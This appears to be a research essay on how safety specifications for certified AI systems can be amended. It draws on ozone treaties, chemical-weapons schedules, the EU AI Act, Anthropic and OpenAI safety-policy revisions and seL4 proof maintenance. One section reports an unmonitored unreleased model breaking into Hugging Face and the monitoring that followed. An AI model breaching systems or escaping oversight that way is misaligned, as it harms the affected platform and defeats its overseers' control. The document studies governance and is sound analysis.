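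Governments add a chemical through an *amendment*. The procedure comes from the parent treaty, the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law edition). An amendment also requires six months' notice and, if consensus fails, a two-thirds vote, but it binds only the governments that ratify it. By default, two thirds of the parties must ratify it before it takes effect for any of them. Governments have often set a lower number, such as 20 for the 1992 Copenhagen amendment.

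Adjustments take effect much faster than amendments. The International Environmental Agreements Database lists one set that governments adopted on 7 December 1995 and that took effect on 5 August 1996. The Kigali Amendment, adopted in October 2016, took effect in January 2019, and a decade after its adoption 22 of the 198 parties had not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

Governments also use adjustments to change the weight given to a chemical, called its *ozone-depleting potential*. A country's limit applies to its tonnes multiplied by that weight. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, in the International Environmental Agreements Database, records that in 1995 the parties lowered the weight of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. This did not change the permitted tonnage, because methyl bromide has its own limit and the baseline shrank in proportion.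 But where several chemicals share a limit, lowering one weight lets a country use more of that chemical. To guard against this, the Protocol requires the same vote for a new weight as for a new limit. The grid's parties could do the same for changes to the world model.

Under the original 1987 *Article 2*, also from the Ozone Secretariat, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the listed chemicals, so the countries that used the most had the most power to block new limits. The equivalent on the grid would be to weight votes by electricity sold, which would give the operator a veto. The present rule instead lets developing countries and industrialised countries each block a change as a group.

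A government that loses the vote can still withdraw from the Protocol or quietly fail to comply. The grid operator could do neither if software enforced the new ceiling, so it has more reason than a government to refuse majority rule at the outset.

### From a freeze to a phase-out

The 1987 protocol froze consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, at its 1986 level. Consumption had to fall to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. The second cut would take effect unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it, which was more support than they needed to add a new cut.

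Governments replaced the 50 per cent step with stricter ones before it took effect. The dates in the table are for industrialised countries, except in the 2007 row.

| Year | Route | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Adjustment | End CFC use by 2000 |
| 1990 | Amendment | Add carbon tetrachloride and other chemicals; create a fund for developing countries |
| 1992 | Adjustment | End CFC use by 1996 |
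| 1992 | Amendment | Add methyl bromide and the HCFCs, a milder substitute for CFCs |
| 1997 | Adjustment | End most methyl bromide use by 2005 |
| 2007 | Adjustment | End nearly all HCFC use in developing countries by 2030, ten years earlier than planned |
| 2016 | Amendment | Add the HFCs, a substitute that does not harm ozone |

Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme during the first negotiations, called this approach "start and strengthen", according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*. A government could accept the first limits without knowing how strict they would eventually become, and by the time governments negotiated the next limits, its industry had some experience with substitutes.

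The treaty has largely succeeded. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports a 99.5 per cent phase-out of ozone-depleting substances. ScienceAlert, citing the 2022 scientific assessment, reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica should recover by about 2066. Recovery is slow because the old chemicals remain in the atmosphere for decades, so each year of delay in tightening a limit had lasting effects.

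Manufacturers adopted HFCs because they do not destroy ozone, but many warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding them to the protocol in 2009, and governments took seven years to agree, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). India, for example, must freeze its use in 2028, then cut it by 10 per cent in 2032 and 85 per cent in 2047. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the Kigali Amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

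The Protocol's original measure could not have detected this danger, because HFCs have an ozone-depleting potential of zero. A country could have used any amount of them without changing its score. The parties needed a second weight, for warming, before they could set an HFC limit.

### Experts, exemptions and money

The parties must base adjustments on assessments by expert panels, which report at least every four years on the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes. The panels can't change a limit themselves. Because they report on a regular schedule, governments don't have to agree that something has gone wrong before the panels review the evidence.

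New findings can also have to wait for the next edition of the scientific assessment. NOAA, the American agency that helps run the assessment, required every paper cited in the 2026 edition to be accepted by a journal by 1 June 2026. The panels can deal with urgent matters between editions. For instance, IISD described how they found from the atmosphere that emissions of HFC-23, an especially long-lived greenhouse gas, were higher than countries' reports implied. A grid regulator would similarly need measurements that did not come from the operator.

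The assumptions behind the treaty's exemptions can also go out of date. Methyl bromide is still legal for treating goods in quarantine, and in July 2026 delegates were discussing the continued use in aircraft of halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing chemical, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The largest known problem is *feedstocks*, chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Governments exempted them assuming that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6 per cent and found that production was rising. If this continues, they estimate that the ozone layer at middle latitudes will recover about seven years later (range 6 to 11) than it would at the assumed leakage rate.

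Better evidence did not lead directly to a tighter rule. In November 2025 the parties tried and failed to agree on feedstocks (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). An exemption creates a group that benefits from it, and those who want to end it need a new agreement.

Developing countries received extra time and funding. The 1995 adjustments, for example, let them comply with certain limits ten years later than other parties, and since 1990 the Multilateral Fund has helped pay for their new equipment and training. This help made stricter limits affordable to countries that had contributed little to the damage. It probably also helped win their votes, since as a group they can block an adjustment.

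Funding is now falling behind the commitments. The parties' technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1,230 million and $1,692 million for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Governments agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. The total is little more than half the lower estimate, and less than the $965 million for 2024–2026. A party to the grid agreement that accepts a tighter ceiling in return for future payments would want the money secured before the ceiling changes.

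### Novichok agents and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the treaty's lists, called schedules. The schedules determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection. Novichoks, a family of Soviet-developed nerve agents, were not on any schedule when someone used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018.

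The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of them in October 2018. Under Article XV of the Convention, the head of the organisation that runs it evaluates a technical change like this, and the organisation's 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no state objects within 90 days, it is approved for all member states. If any state objects, the change goes to the full conference of member states.

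The Council recommended the proposal in January 2019, but Russia objected and proposed its own longer list. Other governments doubted that one group on that list met the criteria for listing. Russia dropped that group, and in November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The changes, the first to the schedules, took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

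Governments had been reluctant for years to discuss Novichoks openly, partly because a published chemical structure can help someone make the weapon. AI safety specifications could have the same problem. If the grid's parties publish a clause about a newly discovered weakness, they also reveal the weakness to attackers. They might need to keep some clauses confidential until the controller can deal with the weaknesses they describe, though people outside the agreement could not then check what had changed.

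The general ban is harder to copy in an AI safety specification. An inspector or court can decide that an unlisted chemical was a weapon, but a certificate checker cannot apply a clause against "anything else dangerous" unless the world model defines what counts as dangerous.

### When the world model has no variable for the hazard

Suppose the region's gas-fired power stations receive fuel through pipelines whose pumps run on electricity. Engineers discover that a local power cut can stop a pump, lower the gas pressure and shut down a power station, which cuts power to more pumps. The controller's world model tracks power lines, generators and demand, but has no variable for gas pressure because its designers assumed fuel would always be available.

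The certificate still proves that the probability of a long hospital blackout is at most 0.8 in 10,000 in that model, but it doesn't cover blackouts that spread through the gas network. When the engineers learned that both power lines cross a flood plain, they could correct the probability that two modelled components fail together. They can't make a similar correction for the gas network because the model has no component for it.

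If the hospitals propose a rule that the controller must keep gas pressure above some level, the checker cannot evaluate it because the model doesn't include gas pressure. The engineers first have to model the pressure, the pumps and how each affects the power supply. Then the verifier has to test the controller again, and how much of the old proof it can reuse depends on that proof's structure.

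Sometimes the specification can stay as it is. The existing ceiling covers a long hospital blackout from any cause, so the verifier can apply it unchanged once the model includes gas. Suppose the gas problem adds between 0.05 and 5 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, depending on how quickly pressure falls. The total would be between 0.85 and 5.8 in 10,000. The controller would still comply at the low end, but at the high end the risk would be almost six times the ceiling.

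In other cases the specification has to change as well. Low gas pressure would also leave homes without heating in winter, a harm that the ceiling does not cover. Even with a perfect model of the gas network, a controller could protect the hospitals by letting homes go cold and still meet the specification. The parties would need to agree on a new limit, as governments did for HFCs.

Somebody also has to notice the hazard. Scientists found the Antarctic ozone hole in measurements they published in 1985, and their models had not predicted it. The grid's operators should therefore investigate power stations that shut down unexpectedly, even when the hospitals lose no power, because such a shutdown may be the only sign of a missing variable.

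### Acting before the evidence is settled

Governments signed the Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The preamble they adopted in London in 1990 refers to "precautionary measures" and makes the eventual elimination of ozone-depleting substances depend on developments in science (*Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, likumi.lv text).

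The grid's parties could similarly impose an interim limit while engineers study the gas network, for example by switching to a controller, certified in advance, that keeps more battery power in reserve. Suppose this costs $600,000 over the six-month study. If the worst estimate is right, the gas problem adds 2.5 in 10,000 to the risk of a long hospital blackout over that period. If such a blackout is valued at $10 billion, the added expected loss is $2.5 million. If the extra reserve would remove this added risk entirely, it is worth the money as long as the worst estimate has more than a 24 per cent chance of being right.

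The parties may reasonably act at a lower probability than this, because they agreed on a ceiling rather than a comparison of costs. But if the hospitals can demand extra reserves at the operator's expense whenever they suspect a problem, they have little reason to be selective, and staff may stop taking the alarms seriously after too many false ones.

A single alarming measurement can also mislead. The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that the next year's hole was the largest in a decade, but scientists attributed its size mainly to unusual winds and still expected recovery by the 2070s. Tightening the limits after every large hole and loosening them after every small one would have meant reacting to the weather. Governments avoid this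 by relying on assessments that cover several years of data, but that approach would be too slow for a hazard that could cause a blackout next winter.

Guaranteed-safe AI puts the burden of proof on the operator before deployment, because the operator cannot run the controller without a certificate. Once the controller is running, the burden tends to shift to whoever thinks the world model is wrong. The feedstock dispute shows that this burden can be hard to meet, even with measurements that contradict the original assumption.

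One remedy would be to let an independent panel return the burden of proof to the operator. If the panel found good evidence of a hazard missing from the model, the interim limit would apply at once and last until the operator obtained a certificate that covered the hazard. The panel would need to show only that the hazard was plausible and serious enough to change the result, not that it was likely. Since the hospitals might then benefit from delay, the limit should end after a fixed period unless the panel renewed it. The operator could still reasonably object to paying for an unproven danger, so the parties might share the cost until the study was complete.

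### The EU's threshold for powerful AI models

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations normally owe extra duties for *systemic risk*. The Act has no formula for updating this threshold, but Article 51 lets the European Commission change it by a *delegated act*, which does not need a new law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

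As with an adjustment to the Protocol, the change would bind everyone the rule covers without any of them having to ratify it. Developers have no vote on it, although they can rewrite their own safety policies as they please after an incident. The Commission could lower the number if smaller models became dangerous, or raise it if training on that scale became routine and harmless.

The threshold was still 10²⁵ operations when Ansari described it in April 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have used its power to change it. It has less need to do so because the Act also lets it designate an individual model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can therefore respond to a model that is dangerous for reasons other than its size, which it could not do by changing the threshold. The developer can later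 ask the Commission to reconsider the designation.

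## AI developers' safety policies: why loosening differs from tightening

The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold by the same procedure, but the direction of a change matters much more for a system that runs under a certificate. If a new specification permits everything the old one did, any policy that met the old one also meets the new one, so every existing certificate still holds. If the new specification permits less, nobody can assume that any existing certificate still holds.

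The verifier certified the grid controller at no more than 0.8 in 10,000. If the parties loosen the ceiling from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the checker only has to compare two numbers, and the controller passes. If they tighten it to 1 in 100,000, the certified figure has to be eight times lower, so the engineers must prove a tighter bound for the same controller or build a new one. The old certificate would still cover a small tightening, say to 0.9 in 10,000.

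Failure to find a sharper proof doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, because the 0.8 is an upper limit, not an estimate. Verifiers keep proofs manageable by assuming the worst wherever the details are complicated, for example that the hospitals' backup generators never start in freezing weather. The true figure in the world model might be only 0.05 in 10,000. To show that the controller breaks the new ceiling, someone would have to prove a lower limit, for instance that the probability is at least 0.3 in 10,000. Without either proof, the parties still know only that the probability is at most 0.8 in 10,000.

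Many amendments loosen one clause and tighten another. For example, the parties might raise the hospitals' ceiling and add a new limit for the care homes. If the specification is a list of clauses that must all hold, the old certificate still covers the relaxed clause, and the verifier only has to prove the new one.

### Why loosening is often harder to adopt

Loosening a specification is easy to verify but can reduce safety. When the ceiling rises to 1 in 1,000, the patients are no worse off at first, because the same controller keeps running. But the operator presumably asked for the higher ceiling in order to use it. It will train a controller with smaller reserves, certified at perhaps 9 in 10,000, and the patients could then face more than eleven times the old certified risk. If a long hospital blackout again counts as a $10 billion loss, the extra risk of 8.2 in 10,000 is an expected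 loss of up to $8.2 million a year.

Tightening takes more work to verify, but it rarely puts patients at greater risk. Amendment rules therefore often require more support to loosen a limit than to tighten it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, for instance, required a larger majority to cancel a planned cut than to add one. For the grid, the rules might let any two of the three parties lower the ceiling but require all three to agree to raise it.

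Nobody needs an amendment to be more careful than the rules require. The operator can run a controller with extra reserves whenever it likes, provided it has a certificate. But the hospitals can't count on those reserves, because the operator can remove them without asking.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic and OpenAI have each tightened and loosened their published safety policies. These policies are voluntary commitments by single companies, not agreements between several parties, and neither company wrote its policy as a formal specification. They still show what a rule-maker does when its own limits become hard to meet.

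The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels according to how dangerous their capabilities were. Higher levels required stricter security and safeguards against misuse. Anthropic promised to pause development or delay release if it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the requirements for them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same period, described the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

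Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy described one situation that might justify a large loosening. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe, the company could imagine relaxing the restrictions after consulting governments. Ordinary competition did not count as such an emergency. A footnote explained that dangerous language models at other companies would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

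The table compares that version with two later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 (2025) and version 3.0 (2026).

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause development or delay release | Use equivalent interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete it | No general duty to pause; delay only in certain competitive situations |
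| A rival's model is dangerous | No reason to lower a safety level | May justify weaker safeguards, if the company admits the overall risk and presses the US government to regulate | May form part of the case for going ahead |
| Safeguards for future models | Define each level before reaching it | Partly defined, with more to follow | No fixed list; the company recommends that developers argue strongly that the risk is contained |

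Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has a significant lead, and the promise lasts only as long as the lead. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic will wait until it has matched them.

Smaller changes had come earlier. Anthropic (2026) reports in its history of the policy that it once finished a round of tests three days late, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard by excluding more kinds of attack by its own employees. It also made the policy stricter in places. In April 2026, for example, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, the power to request outside reviews of its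 risk reports.

Readers did not always notice the loosening. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released a model at the third safety level without fully defining the fourth, though it had promised in 2023 to do so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The marked-up text of that revision discussed the change, but the main history page did not explicitly flag it.

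### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for version 3.0. First, its tests could no longer establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models became available before such trials could finish. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone; Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which described the highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

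Uncertain test results had been manageable under version 2.2. If the company could not show that a model was below a threshold, it would treat the model as above it, much as a guaranteed-safe system may not run without a certificate. That rule works as long as the company can meet the stricter requirements for models above the threshold, but once it can't, uncertainty alone is enough to stop development.

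The pledge was originally meant to make the company stop, so a critic could answer that the policy was about to work as intended. Anthropic replies that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would determine the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

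Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had relied on Anthropic's earlier promises. He argued that breaking them would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He credited Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke the old rule. In a second post under the same title, he described the new document as a plan rather than a set of commitments, since the company can change it at any time.

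People outside Anthropic had reason to rely on its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. But none of those people had a vote on changes to the policy. Anthropic's board approves each change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whether the change loosens or tightens the policy.

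The Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, which gives it some influence over that vote. However, all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the Trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), published when the company's shares began trading that November. Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to override the trustees in a dispute over safety.

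Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have required a model that dramatically accelerated AI development to be secured, at a minimum, against theft by hostile states. Under version 3.0, the company's own plan for a similar threshold consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports with outside review, while the stronger security is a recommendation to the whole industry. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, reports that Anthropic told the American stock-market regulator in November 2026 that this threshold should count as already reached. The old rule named a security standard that the company would have had to meet or openly abandon, though Anthropic had never finished defining that standard and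 could have lowered it in response to a rival.

A company that loosens its written safety policy does not always act less cautiously. In October 2026 a critic, Nathan Calvin, listed the loss of the pledge among his complaints about Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly decisions, including strict filtering of biological information and the delay of a model called Mythos. These decisions are evidence of restraint, but an outsider can't tell from them what the company would do next time.

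### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced an earlier rule against releasing any model the company rated above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk did not increase.

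A clause that relaxes a limit in response to a rival's actions loosens the specification on the day the parties adopt it, even if no rival ever acts. Suppose the grid's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 rose to 5 in 10,000 whenever a neighbouring network exceeded 5 in 10,000. The new specification would permit everything the old one did and more. The parties should therefore apply their voting rule for loosening when they adopt the clause, because no vote will be needed when the higher ceiling takes effect.

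The condition about overall risk is also hard to apply. Another dangerous model will nearly always add some risk, so someone has to decide how small an increase counts as none. If one developer has created a risk of 5 in 10,000, another might reasonably regard an extra 0.5 in 10,000 as minor. But if five developers reason this way, the total rises by half, to 7.5 in 10,000. Anthropic's version 3.0 partly guards against this by requiring both the board and the Trust to approve the risk report when such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it by themselves.

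### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cites both developments as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training.

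Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Much of its research on Astra and hacking would also wait until it met a tougher security standard. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023.

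The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. Monitoring became compulsory for the most capable training runs and required roughly 20 per cent more computing. The article described the framework as the document OpenAI had used to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. The break-in happened before any such decision, so a stricter limit on releases would not have prevented it, and OpenAI had to extend its rules to an earlier stage.

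By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each stage, from research to use by employees to public release. The company now trained its most advanced models without live internet access and monitored every internal use that involved tools. It acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases.

OpenAI could pause training and add monitoring before it finished rewriting the framework, because no rule prohibited extra precautions. The grid's parties have less freedom to do this, because even a more conservative controller needs its own certificate before it can run.

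### Rules that allow only tightening

A *one-way rule* forbids any loosening, so the parties can lower the grid's ceiling but never raise it. Aarne and Petrie considered the opposite ratchet for AI chips, under which rules could only become more permissive.

The main attraction of a one-way rule is that other people can rely on the limit. If the hospitals know that the ceiling will never rise, they can safely spend less on backup generators. The rule also stops a party from loosening a limit by small steps, each with a plausible explanation, until little of it remains. It also gives attackers less reason to capture the amendment channel, because they could use it only to impose stricter limits. Stricter limits could still do damage, but they would not let the operator trade the hospitals' safety for cheaper power.

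Software can enforce a tightening-only rule on a numerical ceiling by rejecting any number higher than the current one. For more complicated clauses, the rule could require whoever proposes a change to prove that the new specification permits nothing the old one forbade. The rule would also have to cover the world model, because the operator could otherwise loosen the terms by revising an assumption, such as how often storms occur.

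Even with that gap closed, one-way rules tend to accumulate errors. Suppose the best ceiling is 1 in 10,000, and each yearly review produces an estimate of 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 in 10,000 with equal probability. If the parties can move the ceiling both ways, it stays near the right value on average. Under a one-way rule, it sticks at 0.8 after the first review that is too strict, and the chance of this happening within five years is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 per cent. The operator would then be paying for reserves that nobody needs, and reviews with larger errors would push the ceiling lower still.

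Anthropic may have loosened its policy to correct a mistake. In 2023 the company treated early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for the third safety level. In 2024 it decided that the abilities it had described did not justify such strict safeguards, so it made them a trigger for further tests instead. A rule that allowed only tightening would have prevented this change. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company has corrected a mistake or escaped an inconvenient rule, so some would prefer to forbid all loosening.

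One-way rules can also produce limits that nobody can meet all at once. Suppose the region can hold 100 megawatts in reserve for the worst winter night. After separate incidents in different years, the parties require 60 for the hospitals, 30 for the care homes and 20 for home heating. Each limit is reasonable, but they add up to 110, so no controller can satisfy them all and the verifier will never find a certificate. Under a two-way rule, the parties would relax one of the limits while the region built more capacity. Under a one-way rule enforced by software, they could not lawfully run any controller, so the hospitals would lose power.

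An AI developer in that position can at least stop training, so an impossible requirement is less dangerous for it than for a power grid. If the same limits applied to all developers, it would be reasonable for them to pause until someone found a way to meet the limits. Anthropic's objection was about the case where only one company is bound.

Third, the one-way rule makes parties reluctant to accept strict limits at the outset. Suppose the grid agreement is worth $5 million a year to the operator. A ceiling of 0.5 in 10,000 will probably cost it $2 million a year, but there is a 20 per cent chance that fuel prices will rise and the cost will be $30 million. If the ceiling is permanent, the operator expects to pay 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = $7.6 million a year, so it refuses. If the parties would relax the ceiling when fuel prices rise, reducing the cost in that case to $4 million, the operator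 expects to pay $2.4 million a year and accepts. The hospitals then have the stricter ceiling in most years, which they could not have obtained under the one-way rule.

A developer that cannot loosen its policy will also be reluctant each time it considers tightening it. Parties will adopt a precaution on weaker evidence if they know they can reverse it, which matters when a hazard is new and engineers are still investigating it. Anthropic might well have promised less in 2023 if it had been unable to loosen its policy. In 2026 it said that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

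### Non-regression in environmental law

Environmental lawyers call a ban on weakening existing protection a *non-regression* clause. Some of these clauses have exceptions that deal with the same difficulties. Under a 1987 addition to the American Clean Water Act, regulators who renew a factory's permit generally may not relax its pollution limits. They can make an exception if they made a technical mistake or if new information would have justified a weaker limit from the start. If the factory installed the required equipment and ran it properly but still could not meet the limit, they can also relax the limit to what the factory actually achieved. Even then, the weaker limit must not breach the standards for the river.

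By these criteria, Anthropic's change to its trigger for self-copying models might qualify as a response to new information. Dropping its pledge to pause would be harder to justify, because the company did so before reaching the levels it expected to be unable to meet. The Act also makes no exception for companies whose rivals pollute more.

In their 2020 trade agreement, the European Union and Britain each promised not to weaken environmental protection below its level at the end of that year in ways that affect trade or investment between them. This is a fixed minimum, not a ratchet, so either side can try a stricter rule and later return to the minimum. The grid's parties could similarly agree that the ceiling will never exceed 2 in 10,000 and let it move in both directions below that. The operator would risk less by accepting a strict ceiling, and the hospitals would know how high it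 could go. If the 2 in 10,000 limit turned out to be a mistake, the parties would still need a way to correct it, such as requiring unanimous consent and evidence reviewed by an independent panel.

The strength of these clauses also depends on who can repeal them. In 2016 the French parliament passed a law that included a principle of non-regression, under which environmental protection may only improve, taking account of current scientific and technical knowledge. The same law banned neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees, from September 2018. In December 2020, after a disease had damaged the sugar-beet crop, parliament allowed temporary exceptions to the ban. The principle restrains French ministries, but a later parliament can override it with an ordinary law.

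## The seL4 kernel and neural networks: checking proofs again after a change

Unless a change only loosens the specification, it usually requires *re-verification*, a new check that the system is safe. The amount of work this takes affects the bargaining. The grid's three parties will tolerate a flawed specification for a long time if a new proof takes twenty person-years, but they can correct small mistakes as they find them if it takes an afternoon.

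The best record of the work of checking proofs again after a change comes from seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls access to hardware and keeps programs apart.

### What it costs to keep seL4 verified

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) presented a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, with a machine-checked proof that the C code always follows its specification. The proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. It was about 165,000 lines long, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), or about 19 lines for every line of C.

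The team's fuller account, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), reports that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into general tools, and the team thought it could prove a similar kernel correct in six person-years. The table shows how much effort some later changes took. The figure for reply capabilities comes from *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* and the others from the team's 2014 account.

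| Change to seL4 | Work on the proofs |
|---|---|
| A small local optimisation that took a day to write | 2–3 days |
| A faster route for messages between programs | 5 person-months |
| Reply capabilities, which let a program answer a message | About 1 person-year |
| A specification with fewer permitted results | 18.5 person-months |

The last row is the closest to amending a safety specification. The team wanted to prove that seL4 keeps one program's secrets from another. The old specification sometimes allowed either of two results, so the code could have leaked a secret through its choice between them and still complied. The team therefore had to tighten the specification to allow only one result in each case, then repair the existing proofs. This took about 8 per cent of the effort of the original proof. Proving secrecy took another 20.4 person-months.

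An existing proof can also make a new guarantee easier to prove. The team took 7.4 person-months to prove that a program can't change data it has no right to change. It could prove this about the short, abstract specification and carry the result over to the code, because it had already shown that the code follows the specification. The team estimated that a proof directly about the code would have taken roughly ten times as long.

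The proofs kept growing as the team added more processor types and security properties. In *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification*, Klein and Kolanski (2021) reported a million lines, up from 200,000 at the end of the research project.

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, quotes a review that called verification "a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel". In 2014, for instance, the kernel's verified code for passing messages took 227 processor cycles, while the team's best unverified version took 188. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but the gain did not always justify the work. A grid operator might keep a wasteful controller because verifying a more efficient one would cost more than the energy saved. The hospitals would have more to fear if the operator applied the same reasoning to a safety improvement, because the operator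 would pay for the proof while the hospitals got most of the benefit.

The cost is also hard to predict. A developer on the seL4 mailing list called estimating it "a bit of a black art", and added that anyone who wants a verified feature outside the team's plans has to bring funding. The grid's parties would therefore do better to agree on how to share the cost of a new proof than to fix a sum. They should also be wary of letting the operator employ the only people who can write the proof. An operator that disliked an amendment could say that the proof was difficult, and the hospitals could not tell whether this was true.

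### Why a small change can break many proofs

A large proof consists of thousands of *lemmas*, small results that later steps rely on. A change can break a lemma's proof even though the lemma is still true. Coq, a widely used program for writing and checking proofs, can automatically name the assumptions in a proof. *QED at Large* explains that a slight change to a theorem may alter those names, so a later line that refers to an assumption by its old name fails.

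In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) rewrote small verified programs in ways that provably did not affect the results, then measured how often the old proofs still worked. One program finds the last digit of a number. When they moved its calculation into a separate function, the proof failed because it expanded and simplified only the main program, which now contained just a reference to the new function. On average, the benchmark's own proofs still worked after only 4.3 per cent of the changes that moved code in this way. But replacing or adding a single name repaired 51 of the 54 failures on which Mandiga and Li could try this.

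Other changes break a proof because something it relied on is no longer true, usually an *invariant*, a statement that holds throughout a system's operation. Establishing invariants took 80 per cent of the effort in the larger of the two main steps of the seL4 proof. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a verified garbage collector, a program that finds memory no longer in use and frees it. The original proof did not cover programs that alter existing data. Such programs can make an old object point to a newer one, which invalidated the collector's invariant, so the developers had to strengthen the program, its specification and its proof.

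On the grid, the controller's proof might assume that the batteries always store at least 20 megawatt-hours. If the operator adds a feature that sells battery power to a neighbouring network, the charge may fall below that level, and engineers will have to reconsider every lemma that used the assumption. Renaming a variable could break as many lemmas without affecting anybody's safety. The hospitals can therefore learn very little about how dangerous an amendment is from the number of lemmas it breaks.

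### Containing the damage

Verification effort grows with roughly the square of the size of the specification, according to research on seL4 cited in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes a modular operating system built on the kernel. If that holds, dividing a system into ten independent parts of equal size cuts the total effort to about a tenth. Re-verifying one part after a change then takes about a hundredth of the effort of redoing the undivided proof.

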